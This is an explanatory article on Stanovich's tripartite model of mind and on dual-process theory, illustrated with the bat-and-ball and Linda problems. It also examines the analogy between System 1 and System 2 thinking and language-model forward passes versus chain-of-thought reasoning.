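# The tripartite model of mind and the System 1 and System 2 analogy for language models

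## Background: fast and slow thinking, and how a language model answers

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the tripartite model of mind, a theory of human reasoning, to explain why intelligent people often reason badly. It refines an older division of thinking into fast and slow kinds, which many psychologists call System 1 and System 2. Researchers in artificial intelligence have since borrowed those labels to describe how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce answers. A small arithmetic problem that psychologists have given people for more than twenty years illustrates the human side of the subject.

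### The bat-and-ball problem

Someone buys a bat and a ball for $1.10 altogether, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. The task is to find the price of the ball.

Most people immediately think of 10 cents, which is wrong. A 10-cent ball and a $1.00 bat do add up to $1.10, but the bat would then cost only 90 cents more than the ball, not a dollar more. If the ball costs *b*, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2*b* = 0.10. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

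A *lure* is a tempting wrong answer that a problem is built to suggest. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, said that 10 cents is tempting in the bat-and-ball problem because $1.10 separates naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right price for a ball.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, made the problem the first item of the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test. In the second item, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and test-takers must say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and test-takers must say when it covered half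 the lake. People are tempted to say day 24, but the answer is day 47.

Frederick had four reasons for thinking that the lure comes to mind first, even for people who go on to get the problem right. The lures dominated the wrong answers. On paper questionnaires, some respondents had crossed out 10 cents and written 5 cents next to it, and nobody had done the reverse. Respondents who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. And people do much better on a version in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), but 37 does not split into an obvious answer. The crossed-out answers are the most direct evidence. The guesses about difficulty are weaker, since people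 who get a problem wrong may find it easy for many reasons.

In 2005 Frederick thought that a moment's reflection was enough to show people that 10 cents was wrong, and that catching the mistake was practically the same as solving the problem. That now looks optimistic. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, cognitive scientist Nick Byrd's summary of a 2023 follow-up by Meyer and Frederick, reports that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents even after being told it was incorrect. The follow-up, which covered 59 studies, also suggests that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and that people are often aware of doing so. The wrong answer therefore comes to mind a little less spontaneously than the problem's fame would suggest.

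### Two kinds of thinking

Still, there is an obvious difference between the thinking that produces "10 cents" and the thinking that produces the equation. Beucler and De Nys (2026) illustrate it with multiplication in *When fast is right and slow is wrong*. An adult knows the answer to 3 times 4 immediately but has to work out 34 times 27, which takes effort and means keeping partial results in mind. Frederick gives a more extreme pair of examples. Recognising a maths teacher who walks into the classroom takes no effort, and it makes no difference how clever or motivated the student is. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes a method and the will to apply it, because no number springs to mind.

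Stanovich and his colleague Richard West named these two kinds of thinking System 1 and System 2, terms that Kahneman later made famous. Many psychologists now prefer the terms *Type 1* and *Type 2* processing. Type 1 processing runs by itself once triggered, while Type 2 processing draws on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

Beucler and De Neys regard the idea that fast thinking makes the mistakes and slow thinking corrects them as a simplification that sometimes differs substantially from what the theorists proposed. Fast thinking can also give correct answers, as when people multiply 3 by 4 without deliberating. The bat-and-ball problem is useful because it is unusual in that its designers chose numbers that make the quick answer wrong.

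### Why intelligence is not enough

Anyone who has finished primary school can add $1.05 and 5 cents, yet very capable people get the problem wrong. Frederick gave the three-item test to 3,428 people in 35 studies, most of them undergraduates. Only 17% got all three items right, and 33% got none. Among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who are selected for mathematical talent, 48% had a perfect score. At Princeton the figure was 26%, the same as among people picnicking by the river in Boston before a fireworks display, some of whom may have conferred. At Harvard it was 20%, though that sample, 51 members of a student choir, is too small to be reliable.

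More intelligent people tend to do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Scores had a correlation of 0.43 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) with scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general cognitive ability that employers use, and of 0.44 with the SAT, the American college entrance examination. Differences in Wonderlic scores therefore account for a little under a fifth of the variation in Cognitive Reflection Test scores. The true relation is probably stronger, because a three-item test is a coarse measure and because many of Frederick's respondents came from selective universities and so differed less in ability than the general public does. Even so, intelligence leaves much of the variation unexplained. Woods (2012), in *Book Review*, a discussion of Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, says that knowledge of mathematics, logic and probability is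 necessary but not sufficient for problems like these.

Stanovich set out to solve this puzzle, and stating it takes two definitions. In this literature, *intelligence* is what intelligence tests measure, and general intelligence is whatever the various tests have in common. This usage is deliberately narrower than that of everyday speech and quite a few textbooks, where the word also covers making good decisions. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West object to the wider usage because the common tests contain nothing like the tasks psychologists use to study good decisions.

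Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* defines the two parts of rationality. People are epistemically rational when their beliefs fit the available evidence, and instrumentally rational when their actions are appropriate to their goals and beliefs. Believing, against the evidence, that smoking is harmless is an epistemic failure. A person who knows smoking is dangerous and wants above all to live to ninety, but smokes anyway, is being instrumentally irrational. Answering "10 cents" is a small epistemic failure, since the two sentences of the problem already rule that price out.

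In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich complains that critics reduce rationality to skill at the syllogisms of an introductory philosophy course. The definition above covers much more, including how people handle money, risk and evidence about their health. Stanovich also coined the word *dysrationalia*, modeled on dyslexia, which Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* defines as the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. A two-part model of the mind has some trouble explaining this condition. If intelligence tests measure slow thinking, and slow thinking corrects the lure, then people who score well should correct it. Stanovich therefore split slow thinking into the capacity to carry out a deliberate computation and the goals and habits that determine whether someone starts one.

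### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried this in 1948. According to a written version of a talk by the Google DeepMind researcher Jack Rae (AI Engineer, 2025), Shannon generated sentences from hand-calculated statistics about the words in a textbook. Modern models instead use a very large neural network, whose internal numbers developers adjust during training until it predicts well.

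The process has a few steps, and the comparison with human thinking depends on them.

1. Software cuts the input into *tokens*. A token is a unit of text from a fixed list, the vocabulary. It may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark.
2. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Every layer revises the list at each position, partly by drawing in information from earlier positions in the text. This is how the numbers at the word "ball" can come to reflect the bat and the $1.10 that precede it.
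3. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. High scores become high probabilities, and the whole set adds up to 1.

One run through the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then runs another forward pass on the longer text to get the next token, and the process repeats until the model generates a special token that marks the end. Each generated token therefore requires its own forward pass, though in practice the software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens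 to avoid recomputing them.

A standard language model has a fixed number of layers. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 to produce the next token, whether the question is 3 times 4 or 34 times 27. If the next token has to contain the answer, the model must do the whole calculation in one pass through those layers.

A model can get around this limit by generating intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer and then conditioning on that text. To multiply 34 by 27, for example, it might first generate "34 times 20 is 680, 34 times 7 is 238", and only then the total, 918. Each partial product becomes part of the input, so later passes can use it without deriving it again. A model that generates 300 tokens of working before its answer runs 300 additional forward passes, each of which can build on the tokens before it.

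At first, users got chains of thought mostly by asking for them, for example by telling the model to work step by step. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more probable. In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, Rae (2025) presents Google's version as a way to get past limits on a model's intelligence by using more computation when it answers, and looks ahead to systems that work through millions of tokens.

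### The popular mapping

In the analogy, a single forward pass corresponds to System 1 because it is quick and automatic and produces whatever answer training has made most available. A chain of thought corresponds to System 2 because it is slow, proceeds in steps, and can reach answers that a single pass misses.

The *popular mapping* dates back to at least 2023, when Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, described chatbots as fast thinkers by default. It remains in use at the top of the field. Lee (2026), in *AI shifts toward 'slow thinking' as agent era approaches*, reported that in July 2026 Ed Chi, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, described AI's next milestone as a move from the fast, pattern-recognising thinking associated with System 1 toward the deeper reasoning of System 2. Chi's online biography lists co-inventing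 chain of thought among past work. The remark is still looser than the mapping, because Chi was contrasting stages in the development of AI, whereas the mapping pairs two particular kinds of computation with two kinds of human thinking.

We can't judge whether that pairing is right without first understanding what the terms mean in the human theory. If "System 1" just means quick, then a single forward pass qualifies more or less by definition, and we learn nothing about language models by saying so. If it also implies something about, for instance, working memory or what happens when a quick answer and a considered one conflict, then the mapping makes predictions, some of which could be false.

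## What distinguishes Type 1 from Type 2 processing

The version of dual-process theory that its best-known defenders now hold doesn't include speed in its definition of System 1, though speed is the first thing most people associate with it. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) set out this version in response to a run of critical papers. It was the first time Stanovich had written with Jonathan Evans, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth who had spent decades on a dual-process theory of his own.

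On their account, Type 1 processing is *autonomous*. Once triggered, it needs no direction from higher-level control, and it makes minimal demands on working memory. Type 2 processing requires working memory and involves *cognitive decoupling*, which means holding a copy of a representation apart from one's beliefs about the world in order to manipulate it. They treat most of the features people usually attribute to the two types as correlates, which often accompany one type but don't have to.

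| Status | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Does not require working memory | Requires working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling, mental simulation |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
| Correlate | High capacity, parallel | Limited capacity, serial |
| Correlate | Nonconscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Biased answers | Normative answers (correct by the standards of logic or probability) |
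| Correlate | Tied to context | Abstract |
| Correlate | Automatic | Controlled |
| Correlate | Associative | Rule-based |
| Correlate | Independent of cognitive ability | Correlated with cognitive ability |

Some correlates of Type 2 processing follow from its definition. Working memory is small, so processing that depends on it tends to be slow and sequential. People with a larger working memory, who also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, tend to be better at Type 2 processing. Other correlates hold only in particular settings. In the laboratory, Type 2 processing is associated with correct answers largely because researchers choose novel problems that participants can't solve from experience.

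### Cognitive decoupling

The idea of decoupling comes from research on pretend play. In the 1980s the developmental psychologist Alan Leslie asked how a small child can pretend that a banana is a telephone without becoming confused about bananas. If pretending simply added "this is a telephone" to the child's beliefs, the child would start expecting bananas to ring. Leslie proposed that the child copies the representation of the banana and keeps the copy separate from those beliefs. The child can then use the copy to pretend that the banana is a telephone while still believing that it is food.

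Adults do the same when they plan. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an online essay on the theory, describes someone who sees an apple in a tree and imagines knocking it down with a stone. The imagined apple falls, but the person never concludes that the real one has fallen.

Reasoning problems need decoupling too. Someone who checks the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem might go through these steps:

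1. Suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, without yet believing it.
2. Work out what follows. The bat costs a dollar more, so it costs $1.10.
3. Add the two supposed prices, which gives $1.20.
4. Compare this with the stated total, $1.10. The figures conflict, so the supposition has to go and the stated facts stay.
5. Suppose 5 cents instead. The bat then costs $1.05, the total is $1.10, and nothing conflicts.

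Throughout, the person has to keep the stated prices apart from the supposed ones, which takes up working memory. Evans had always emphasized working memory, and Stanovich decoupling. They regard their definitions as compatible, since working memory capacity and the ability to sustain decoupling both correlate highly with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems). In *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, Stanovich and Toplak (2012) treat specifically the ability to sustain decoupling as the key feature of Type 2 processing.

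The two definitions don't quite match, though. Two abilities can correlate highly without being the same. Someone who repeats a phone number while looking for a pen is using working memory, but it's hard to see what they are supposing. Evans and Stanovich use "decoupling" more broadly than usual when they count it as a feature of all working memory tasks.

### Why the theorists dropped "System 1" and "System 2"

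Stanovich introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 as neutral names for features shared by about a dozen existing theories. By 2004, a similar list of his had 23 theories. He and Evans now discourage the labels. "Two systems" suggests that exactly two brain mechanisms produce the two types of processing, which is a stronger claim than most theorists want to make, and some authors had used the phrase to mean only two types of processing.

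"System 1" is a worse label than "System 2" because it covers so many different processes. Stanovich replaced it with the *autonomous set of systems*, or TASS, which includes emotional regulation, specialised modules, conditioning, learning that people can't put into words, and rules practised until they run automatically. These have little in common besides autonomy. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, noted that vision is ancient while language is recent and distinctively human, so "the old part of the mind" is also an inaccurate description. System 2 isn't a single system either. In a later paper, Evans compared Type 2 systems to committees that form to deal with one problem and disband afterwards.

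In 2008 Evans also gave a sceptic's summary of the theory, that there is a conscious working memory system and then there is everything else. The 2013 definition is uncomfortably close to this. Type 1 is whatever remains once Type 2 is taken out, so few generalisations hold across it. If we know that a process is Type 1, we know that it runs by itself and doesn't tie up working memory, but not much more.

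Types also differ from *modes*. A mode is a style of Type 2 thinking, and modes vary by degree. Two people can both set up the equation for the price of the ball, one with care and the other in a hurry, and any amount of care in between is possible. Questionnaires on thinking dispositions, such as how much a person enjoys effortful thought or how open they are to contrary evidence, measure modes. (Stanovich later gave these dispositions a level of their own within Type 2.)

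Critics have sometimes taken evidence about modes, or thinking styles, as evidence against types. Newstead, for example, saw a problem for the theory in the lack of correlation between superstitious thinking, which sounds like System 1, and people's faith in their intuitions. Evans and Stanovich replied that superstition belongs to Type 2 because it is a disposition that concerns how people regulate their beliefs. They also rejected the more general argument that there can't be two distinct types because thinking styles lie on a continuum. Cars can travel at a continuous range of speeds and still be a different kind of thing from bicycles.

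### Whether intuition goes first

Dual-process theorists disagree about how the two types interact. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman hold *default-interventionist* theories, in which Type 1 processing quickly supplies a default answer and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Steven Sloman's 1996 theory is *parallel-competitive*. Both types start at the same time and each contributes an answer, and any conflict between the answers has to be resolved.

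On the default-interventionist account of the bat-and-ball problem, "10 cents" comes to mind first, often with a feeling of rightness. A person who feels sure will probably stop there and may never begin the calculation. On the parallel account, the calculation is under way from the start, even in people who end up answering 10 cents, so they should have at least some sense that another answer is coming.

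Evans and Stanovich have two arguments against the parallel design, in which both types of processing work on a problem at the same time. The first is that Type 1 processing is usually much quicker, so it would have to wait for Type 2 before both could contribute to a response. They put more weight on the second, which is that working memory is scarce, and a mind that committed it to every problem would have none left for the problems that matter. They think people use it on a problem only when difficulty, novelty and motivation together call for it. The second argument is good, but it depends on their own definition of Type 2 processing as requiring working memory. Sloman instead distinguishes associative from rule-based processing, and that distinction doesn't imply that rule-based processing uses much working memory.

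Sloman also thought that the best sign of two systems is *simultaneous contradictory belief*, in which a person is drawn to two incompatible answers at once. Evans and Stanovich don't regard this as necessary. Mugg (2015), whose philosophy dissertation *How Many Minds Do We Need?* defends a single reasoning system, gives it more weight. Mugg argues that a single system can't produce contradictory beliefs through simultaneous processes, so a clear case would refute the one-system view. Mugg found no such case in the evidence Sloman relied on.

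Some dual-process theorists also criticize the default-interventionist design. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys objects to the assumption that intuition cannot produce some correct answers. The evidence on this point comes from experiments with time limits and memory loads.

### The objection that the features do not go together

In a 2009 critique of two-system theories, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul asked whether the features listed for each system really occur together.

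1. Theorists tell the two systems apart by a list of paired opposites, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious.
2. The lists pick out two distinct systems only if the features on each list reliably go together.
3. They don't.
4. So the lists give no reason to believe in two systems.

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) point out in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* that six features with two values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the features were perfectly aligned, only two combinations would ever occur, one with all six System 1 values and one with all six System 2 values. The other 62 are potential counterexamples.

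David Melnikoff and John Bargh gave counterexamples in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They concentrated on whether a process is conscious, intentional, efficient and controllable. Skilled typing is unconscious, in that the typist doesn't monitor each keystroke, but it is intentional. People wrongly judge that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words beginning with K come to mind more easily. This error is hard to control, but people generate the examples only because they intend to answer the question. Even "10 cents" is a mixed case. People can't control which answer comes to mind first, but reading the problem produces that answer only if they intend to solve it.

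Evans and Stanovich accept the third step and reject the second. They say that no particular theorist ever claimed perfect alignment, and that no theory in psychology could meet a standard that allows only two of 64 cells to be filled. A distinction between two types needs only one property that every process of one type has and every process of the other lacks. Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson repeated the point against Melnikoff and Bargh in a letter, *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018).

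Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that this defense gives up too much, because a theory has to make predictions. They couldn't see how this one would predict anything if its defining feature need not go with speed, effort, awareness, error or anything else. They also quoted their opponents' own descriptions of Type 1 processes, which Pennycook had called fast, autonomous and high-capacity in 2015 and De Neys had called unconscious in 2017.

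The quotations are embarrassing, but the argument about prediction goes too far, because a feature that need not correlate with everything on the list may still correlate with some of it. Psychologists can test whether a task needs working memory by giving people something else to remember, which should hurt their performance if it does and make little difference if it doesn't. *Theory and Metatheory in the Study of Dual Processing* (2013), Evans and Stanovich's reply to an earlier round of commentary, says that falsifiable predictions come from models of particular tasks and shouldn't be expected from the broad framework, which is reasonable as long as somebody builds those models.

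So the misalignment objection refutes the popular version of the theory, in which a quick answer must also be unconscious, effortless and probably wrong. It doesn't refute the narrower definition, but it does rule out inferring that a process was Type 1 from the speed of the answer, as many users of the theory do.

A smaller version of the 64-cell problem remains, because autonomy and independence from working memory are two properties that can combine in four ways. Evans and Stanovich treat them as one. They say that autonomous processes need no "controlled attention", and that this is another way of saying they make minimal demands on working memory. But practised typing barely uses working memory and still isn't autonomous in the strict sense of being mandatory whenever its stimulus appears, since seeing a keyboard doesn't make a typist start typing. The obvious fix is to count a process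 as autonomous if it runs by itself *once triggered*, and to let a person's goal be part of the trigger. The intuitive answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem then counts as Type 1, as researchers in this field want it to.

### The objection that one process explains both

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had a further argument, which doesn't depend on the list of features.

1. Intuitive judgments follow rules. Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind is a rule.
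2. Deliberate judgments follow rules too, and sometimes the very same ones.
3. If rule-following accounts for both, a second kind of process is unnecessary.
4. So there is one kind of process, which applies different rules in different circumstances.

Arie Kruglanski had already developed such a theory, the *unimodel*. It has a single process whose result depends on parameters that include how hard the relevant information is to extract, how much mental capacity the person has available and how motivated they are to think.

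Kruglanski and Gigerenzer disagree with dual-process theorists about how to explain *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive, and both could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. In the experiments that Evans and Stanovich cite, 71% of participants accepted the argument anyway. Dual-process theorists describe a conflict between Type 1 belief and Type 2 logic, whereas Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a conflict between two rules and think that calling the rules "processes" adds nothing.

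Evans and Stanovich concede that a conflict shows only that two things influence the answer, and that both could act within one process. But they reject the third step, because any automatic system that a computer can model can be described as following rules, so that description can't settle whether one mechanism or two produced the behaviour. Their evidence for two is that time pressure and memory load make people less logical and more belief-driven. If these conditions merely made the task harder, people ought to guess instead.

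A defender of the unimodel can explain even that result by saying that people fall back on low-effort rules when something blocks the demanding ones. Evans and Stanovich find this reply implausible, partly because the two kinds of answer are also associated with activity in different brain regions, and partly because people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer but never cite belief bias as their reason for a wrong one. Kruglanski, commenting in *Only One?* (2013), thought their default-interventionist model had ended up looking much like the unimodel. Mugg goes further and compares reasoning to a mixing board, a single system with a separate switch or slider for each pair of features.

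The narrower definition answers this objection less well than it answers the complaint about misaligned features. Without speed, consciousness and rule use in the definition, the types differ only in whether they use working memory and decoupling. A one-process theory in which the use of working memory varies would predict many of the same results. To sharpen the disagreement, Dewey suggests that the two sides argue over whether the algorithms behind thought fall into two interesting types, possibly divided at the moment when a person detects a conflict and brings in more resources.

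### Three hard cases

An expert's instant correct answer is the easiest of these cases to classify under the 2013 definition. Evans's example is a sports fan with years of experience who predicts results quite well without reflective reasoning. The prediction is Type 1, accurate or not, because it runs by itself. Evans and Stanovich attribute the accuracy to the environment. A *benign* environment contains useful cues that the person has practised, and nobody in it is trying to exploit people who rely on them. In a *hostile* environment, the practised cues are missing, or someone has arranged them for their own advantage, as supermarkets do with their floor plans. The bat-and-ball problem also counts as a hostile environment by this standard.

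The Wason selection task shows how much the difficulty of a reasoning problem can depend on its content. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 3 could break the rule. About 10% of people get it right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, which are the items the rule mentions. With certain realistic content, such as a rule about the legal drinking age, the task becomes much easier and success largely stops correlating with cognitive ability. The logic is the same, but people can use practical experience to find the answer with little effort.

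Slow, biased thinking is common in the abstract version of the task. People who mistakenly pick the matching cards then justify their choice by appealing to the logic of the problem. The choice looks like Type 1 matching, but composing the justification takes working memory and so counts as Type 2. Type 2 processing can also be biased from the start, when people search selectively for support for a conclusion they already like or carefully apply a wrong rule. Slow processing can also be Type 1, as when people learn a task over many trials without ever being able to state the rule.

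A practised rule is harder to classify. A child works out 3 times 4 by adding, while an adult just knows the answer. The rule is the same for both, so the type must describe how a person carries out the rule on a given occasion, not the rule itself. Stanovich has suggested that goals people first adopt by reflection can also become automatic through repetition.

A single calculation can also mix the two types. When a person multiplies 17 by 24, many of the steps, such as 10 times 24, come to mind more or less automatically. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* concludes that Type 2 reasoning consists largely of Type 1 steps, with working memory holding the intermediate results and passing them on. If that is right, a process with Type 1 components isn't necessarily Type 1 as a whole.

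The definition doesn't specify when the child crosses from Type 2 to Type 1 processing. Demands on working memory shrink gradually with practice, and "minimal" is a matter of degree, so one of Evans and Stanovich's two criteria doesn't provide the difference in kind they want. Decoupling may give a clearer boundary, since a person either is or isn't keeping a supposition separate from their beliefs, but it is much harder to observe.

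### What a non-human case would have to show

Psychologists have already had a version of this argument about animals. Rodents have some higher-order control over their behaviour, and chimpanzees have a rudimentary grasp of other minds. Evans therefore advised theorists to claim that System 2 thinking is uniquely *developed* in humans and to stop claiming that it is uniquely present. Deciding such cases takes more than speed, accuracy or a fluent explanation, because each of those can accompany either type. A claim that some non-human system has both types of processing, arranged as Evans and Stanovich describe, has to establish six things:

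1. **Autonomy.** Some of its processing runs to completion once triggered, without direction from a higher level of control.
2. **A working memory.** The system has a limited store for whatever it is currently working on, and researchers can say what that store is.
3. **Selective dependence on that store.** Filling or disrupting the store damages performance on tasks that supposedly need Type 2 processing and leaves Type 1 performance roughly intact.
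4. **Decoupling.** The system can take up a supposition that contradicts its other information, work out the consequences, and afterwards still answer correctly about the real situation.
5. **A difference in kind.** The contrast doesn't reduce to one process running for a shorter or a longer time.
6. **Override.** A default answer is present first, and further processing can suppress it and put another in its place. Reaching a correct answer when there was no default to suppress doesn't count.

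## The autonomous, algorithmic and reflective minds

People can fail to override a wrong first answer because they never suspect it, or because they suspect it but can't keep up the effort of working out a better one. *Distinguishing the reflective, algorithmic, and autonomous minds* (Stanovich, 2009) distinguishes these failures by dividing Type 2 processing into two levels. Those two levels and Type 1 processing make up the tripartite model. Stanovich developed the idea further in the 2011 book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*.

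### Three levels of control

Stanovich took the word "minds" from *Kinds of Minds*, a 1996 book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Evans and Stanovich explain that the word refers to levels in a hierarchy of control, in which higher levels can interrupt or redirect lower ones. It's a slightly unfortunate choice, because it suggests three separate organs.

The *autonomous mind* is the set of Type 1 processes. A person acts on the results of these processes unless something inhibits the response. Stanovich thinks there are few continuous differences between people at this level. Nearly everyone can recognise a face or follow the grammar of a sentence. Intelligence tests concentrate on skills that vary widely, so they leave these abilities out.

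The *algorithmic mind* is the capacity to suppress an autonomous response and to sustain a decoupled simulation. People vary a good deal in this capacity, and psychologists measure the variation with tests of fluid intelligence. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich conjectures that these tests mainly measure the ability to keep a simulation going. Stanovich also offers an evolutionary explanation for why simulation is such hard work: it was dangerous for our ancestors to lose touch with their real surroundings for long, so representations of the real world hold our attention especially strongly.

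The *reflective mind* consists of a person's higher goals and thinking dispositions. Researchers measure dispositions such as the tendency to collect information before deciding, or to hold an opinion only as strongly as the evidence warrants. This level is at the top of the hierarchy because it initiates override, and the algorithmic mind suppresses a response only after that.

That last sentence is shorthand, though it makes the reflective mind sound like a small supervisor inside the head. A person's goals and habits affect how likely they are to stop and check an answer, and their fluid intelligence affects how likely the check is to succeed.

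All three levels draw on stored knowledge. The psychologist David Perkins coined the term *mindware* for the rules, procedures and strategies people can retrieve from memory to solve problems. In the interview with Progress Focused, Stanovich matched different knowledge to each level. The autonomous mind uses evolved knowledge and whatever a person has practised until it is automatic. The algorithmic mind uses small-scale strategies and rules for putting steps in order. The reflective mind uses the person's general knowledge, opinions and considered goals.

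### The bat-and-ball problem, step by step

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich (2020) sorts reasoning errors into five kinds. Two are problems with mindware, and the other three are forms of *miserly processing*, the tendency to use whichever mental process takes the least effort. All five can produce the answer "10 cents", but each arises at a different point in the reasoning.

1. The autonomous mind produces "10 cents". Nothing has gone wrong yet, since almost everyone gets this far.
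2. To do better, the person needs suitable mindware. Here that means arithmetic, and it helps to have a habit of adding up the prices afterwards. A child who doesn't yet understand "costs a dollar more than" has a *mindware gap*, and will answer 10 cents however hard they try. A person can also have *contaminated mindware*, which is learned but harmful. Someone who believes that first instincts are always best has been given a reason not to check.
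3. The reflective mind initiates override. The person notices that something may be off, or just makes a point of checking. If this doesn't happen, the error is a *default to the autonomous mind*. The person knows all the arithmetic and never uses it.
4. The algorithmic mind suppresses "10 cents" and keeps the suppositions about prices apart from the stated facts. If that capacity gives out, the result is an *override failure*. The person starts on the equation, loses the thread, and writes down 10 cents after all.
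5. The simulation has to include the right possibility. If it doesn't, the error is *serial associative cognition*. The person reasons slowly and consciously, but only from the model that is easiest to build: the bat costs a dollar, the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents. Adding the two prices gives $1.10, which seems to confirm the answer. It never occurs to them that the bat might not cost a dollar.

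Serial associative cognition is the least familiar item on the list. It is also the most awkward for a theory of fast and slow thinking, because it is slow but still lets people save effort. Stanovich says it has a *focal bias*, meaning that people focus on the first model that comes to mind and work everything out from there.

A logic puzzle shows this more clearly than the bat and ball. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is, then she is a married person looking at George. If she isn't, then Jack is a married person looking at her. It is easy to miss this and conclude that there's no way to know, because we aren't told whether Anne is married.

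Solving the puzzle takes very little computing power, but the solver must think to try both cases. Stanovich told Progress Focused that intelligence does not strongly limit people's ability to think through all the possibilities in this way, and that they can learn to do it. Practice at an even simpler habit, saying "think of the opposite" at the right moment, has reduced overconfidence and several other biases in experiments.

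According to Woods, Stanovich's book classifies the bat-and-ball error as a failure to initiate override. The follow-up research by Meyer and Frederick makes that look incomplete. Knowingly subtracting one price from the other, as many of their participants seem to have done, sounds more like a short piece of serial associative cognition than like no deliberation at all. And telling people that 10 cents is wrong does the reflective mind's job for them. If failure to initiate override were the whole trouble, far fewer of them should have stuck to that answer. (Some may simply not have cared enough to try again.)

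### The Linda problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist?

Most people choose the second option, which can't be right. The probability that two things are both true is

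P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller),

and since the last term is at most 1, the product can't be larger than P(teller). Suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description and 20 of them are bank tellers. Even if 19 of those 20 are active feminists, 19 is still fewer than 20. Psychologists call the mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

The fallacy is tempting because Linda's description sounds like that of a feminist and nothing like that of a bank teller, so the option that mentions feminism seems to fit her better. Stanovich thinks most people feel no conflict, do little or no Type 2 processing, and default to the autonomous mind.

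People can choose the same wrong answer for different reasons. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould knew that the conjunction was less probable, but he still felt strongly that Linda couldn't just be a bank teller. If someone in his position gave in to that feeling, it would be a true override failure, because Type 2 processing had begun but failed to override the intuition.

Earlier dual-process theorists often called both of these cases override failures. Stanovich reserves the term for people in Gould's position and for what is ordinarily called weak willpower, as when someone on a diet decides against the cake and then eats it. Gould's case also shows a gap in Kahneman and Frederick's suggestion that able people do better on such problems because they are more likely to know the relevant rule and to recognise that it applies. Gould could do both but still had to resist the intuition,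 which takes a separate capacity.

Wrong answers to the Linda problem are harder to diagnose than those to the bat-and-ball problem. Nearly all adults can add two prices, but many have never learned the conjunction rule, so a wrong answer may reflect a mindware gap. Wim De Neys found that people who committed the fallacy answered faster than those who didn't, and that holding something else in working memory sharply reduced correct answers. Both results suggest that the correct answer usually takes Type 2 processing, but they don't show which step failed in the people who got it wrong.

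How well someone has learned a rule affects every later step. Stanovich describes a continuum with five zones, which the conjunction rule can illustrate:

- Someone who has never met the rule has nothing that could conflict with the intuition, so there is no conflict to notice.
- After a statistics course, the same person might be able to state the rule but not see that a story about Linda calls for it.
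- With more practice they notice the conflict, and the intuition wins anyway.
- With more practice still, they notice the conflict and the rule wins.
- Finally the rule becomes automatic. The correct answer comes to mind first, and there is nothing left to override.

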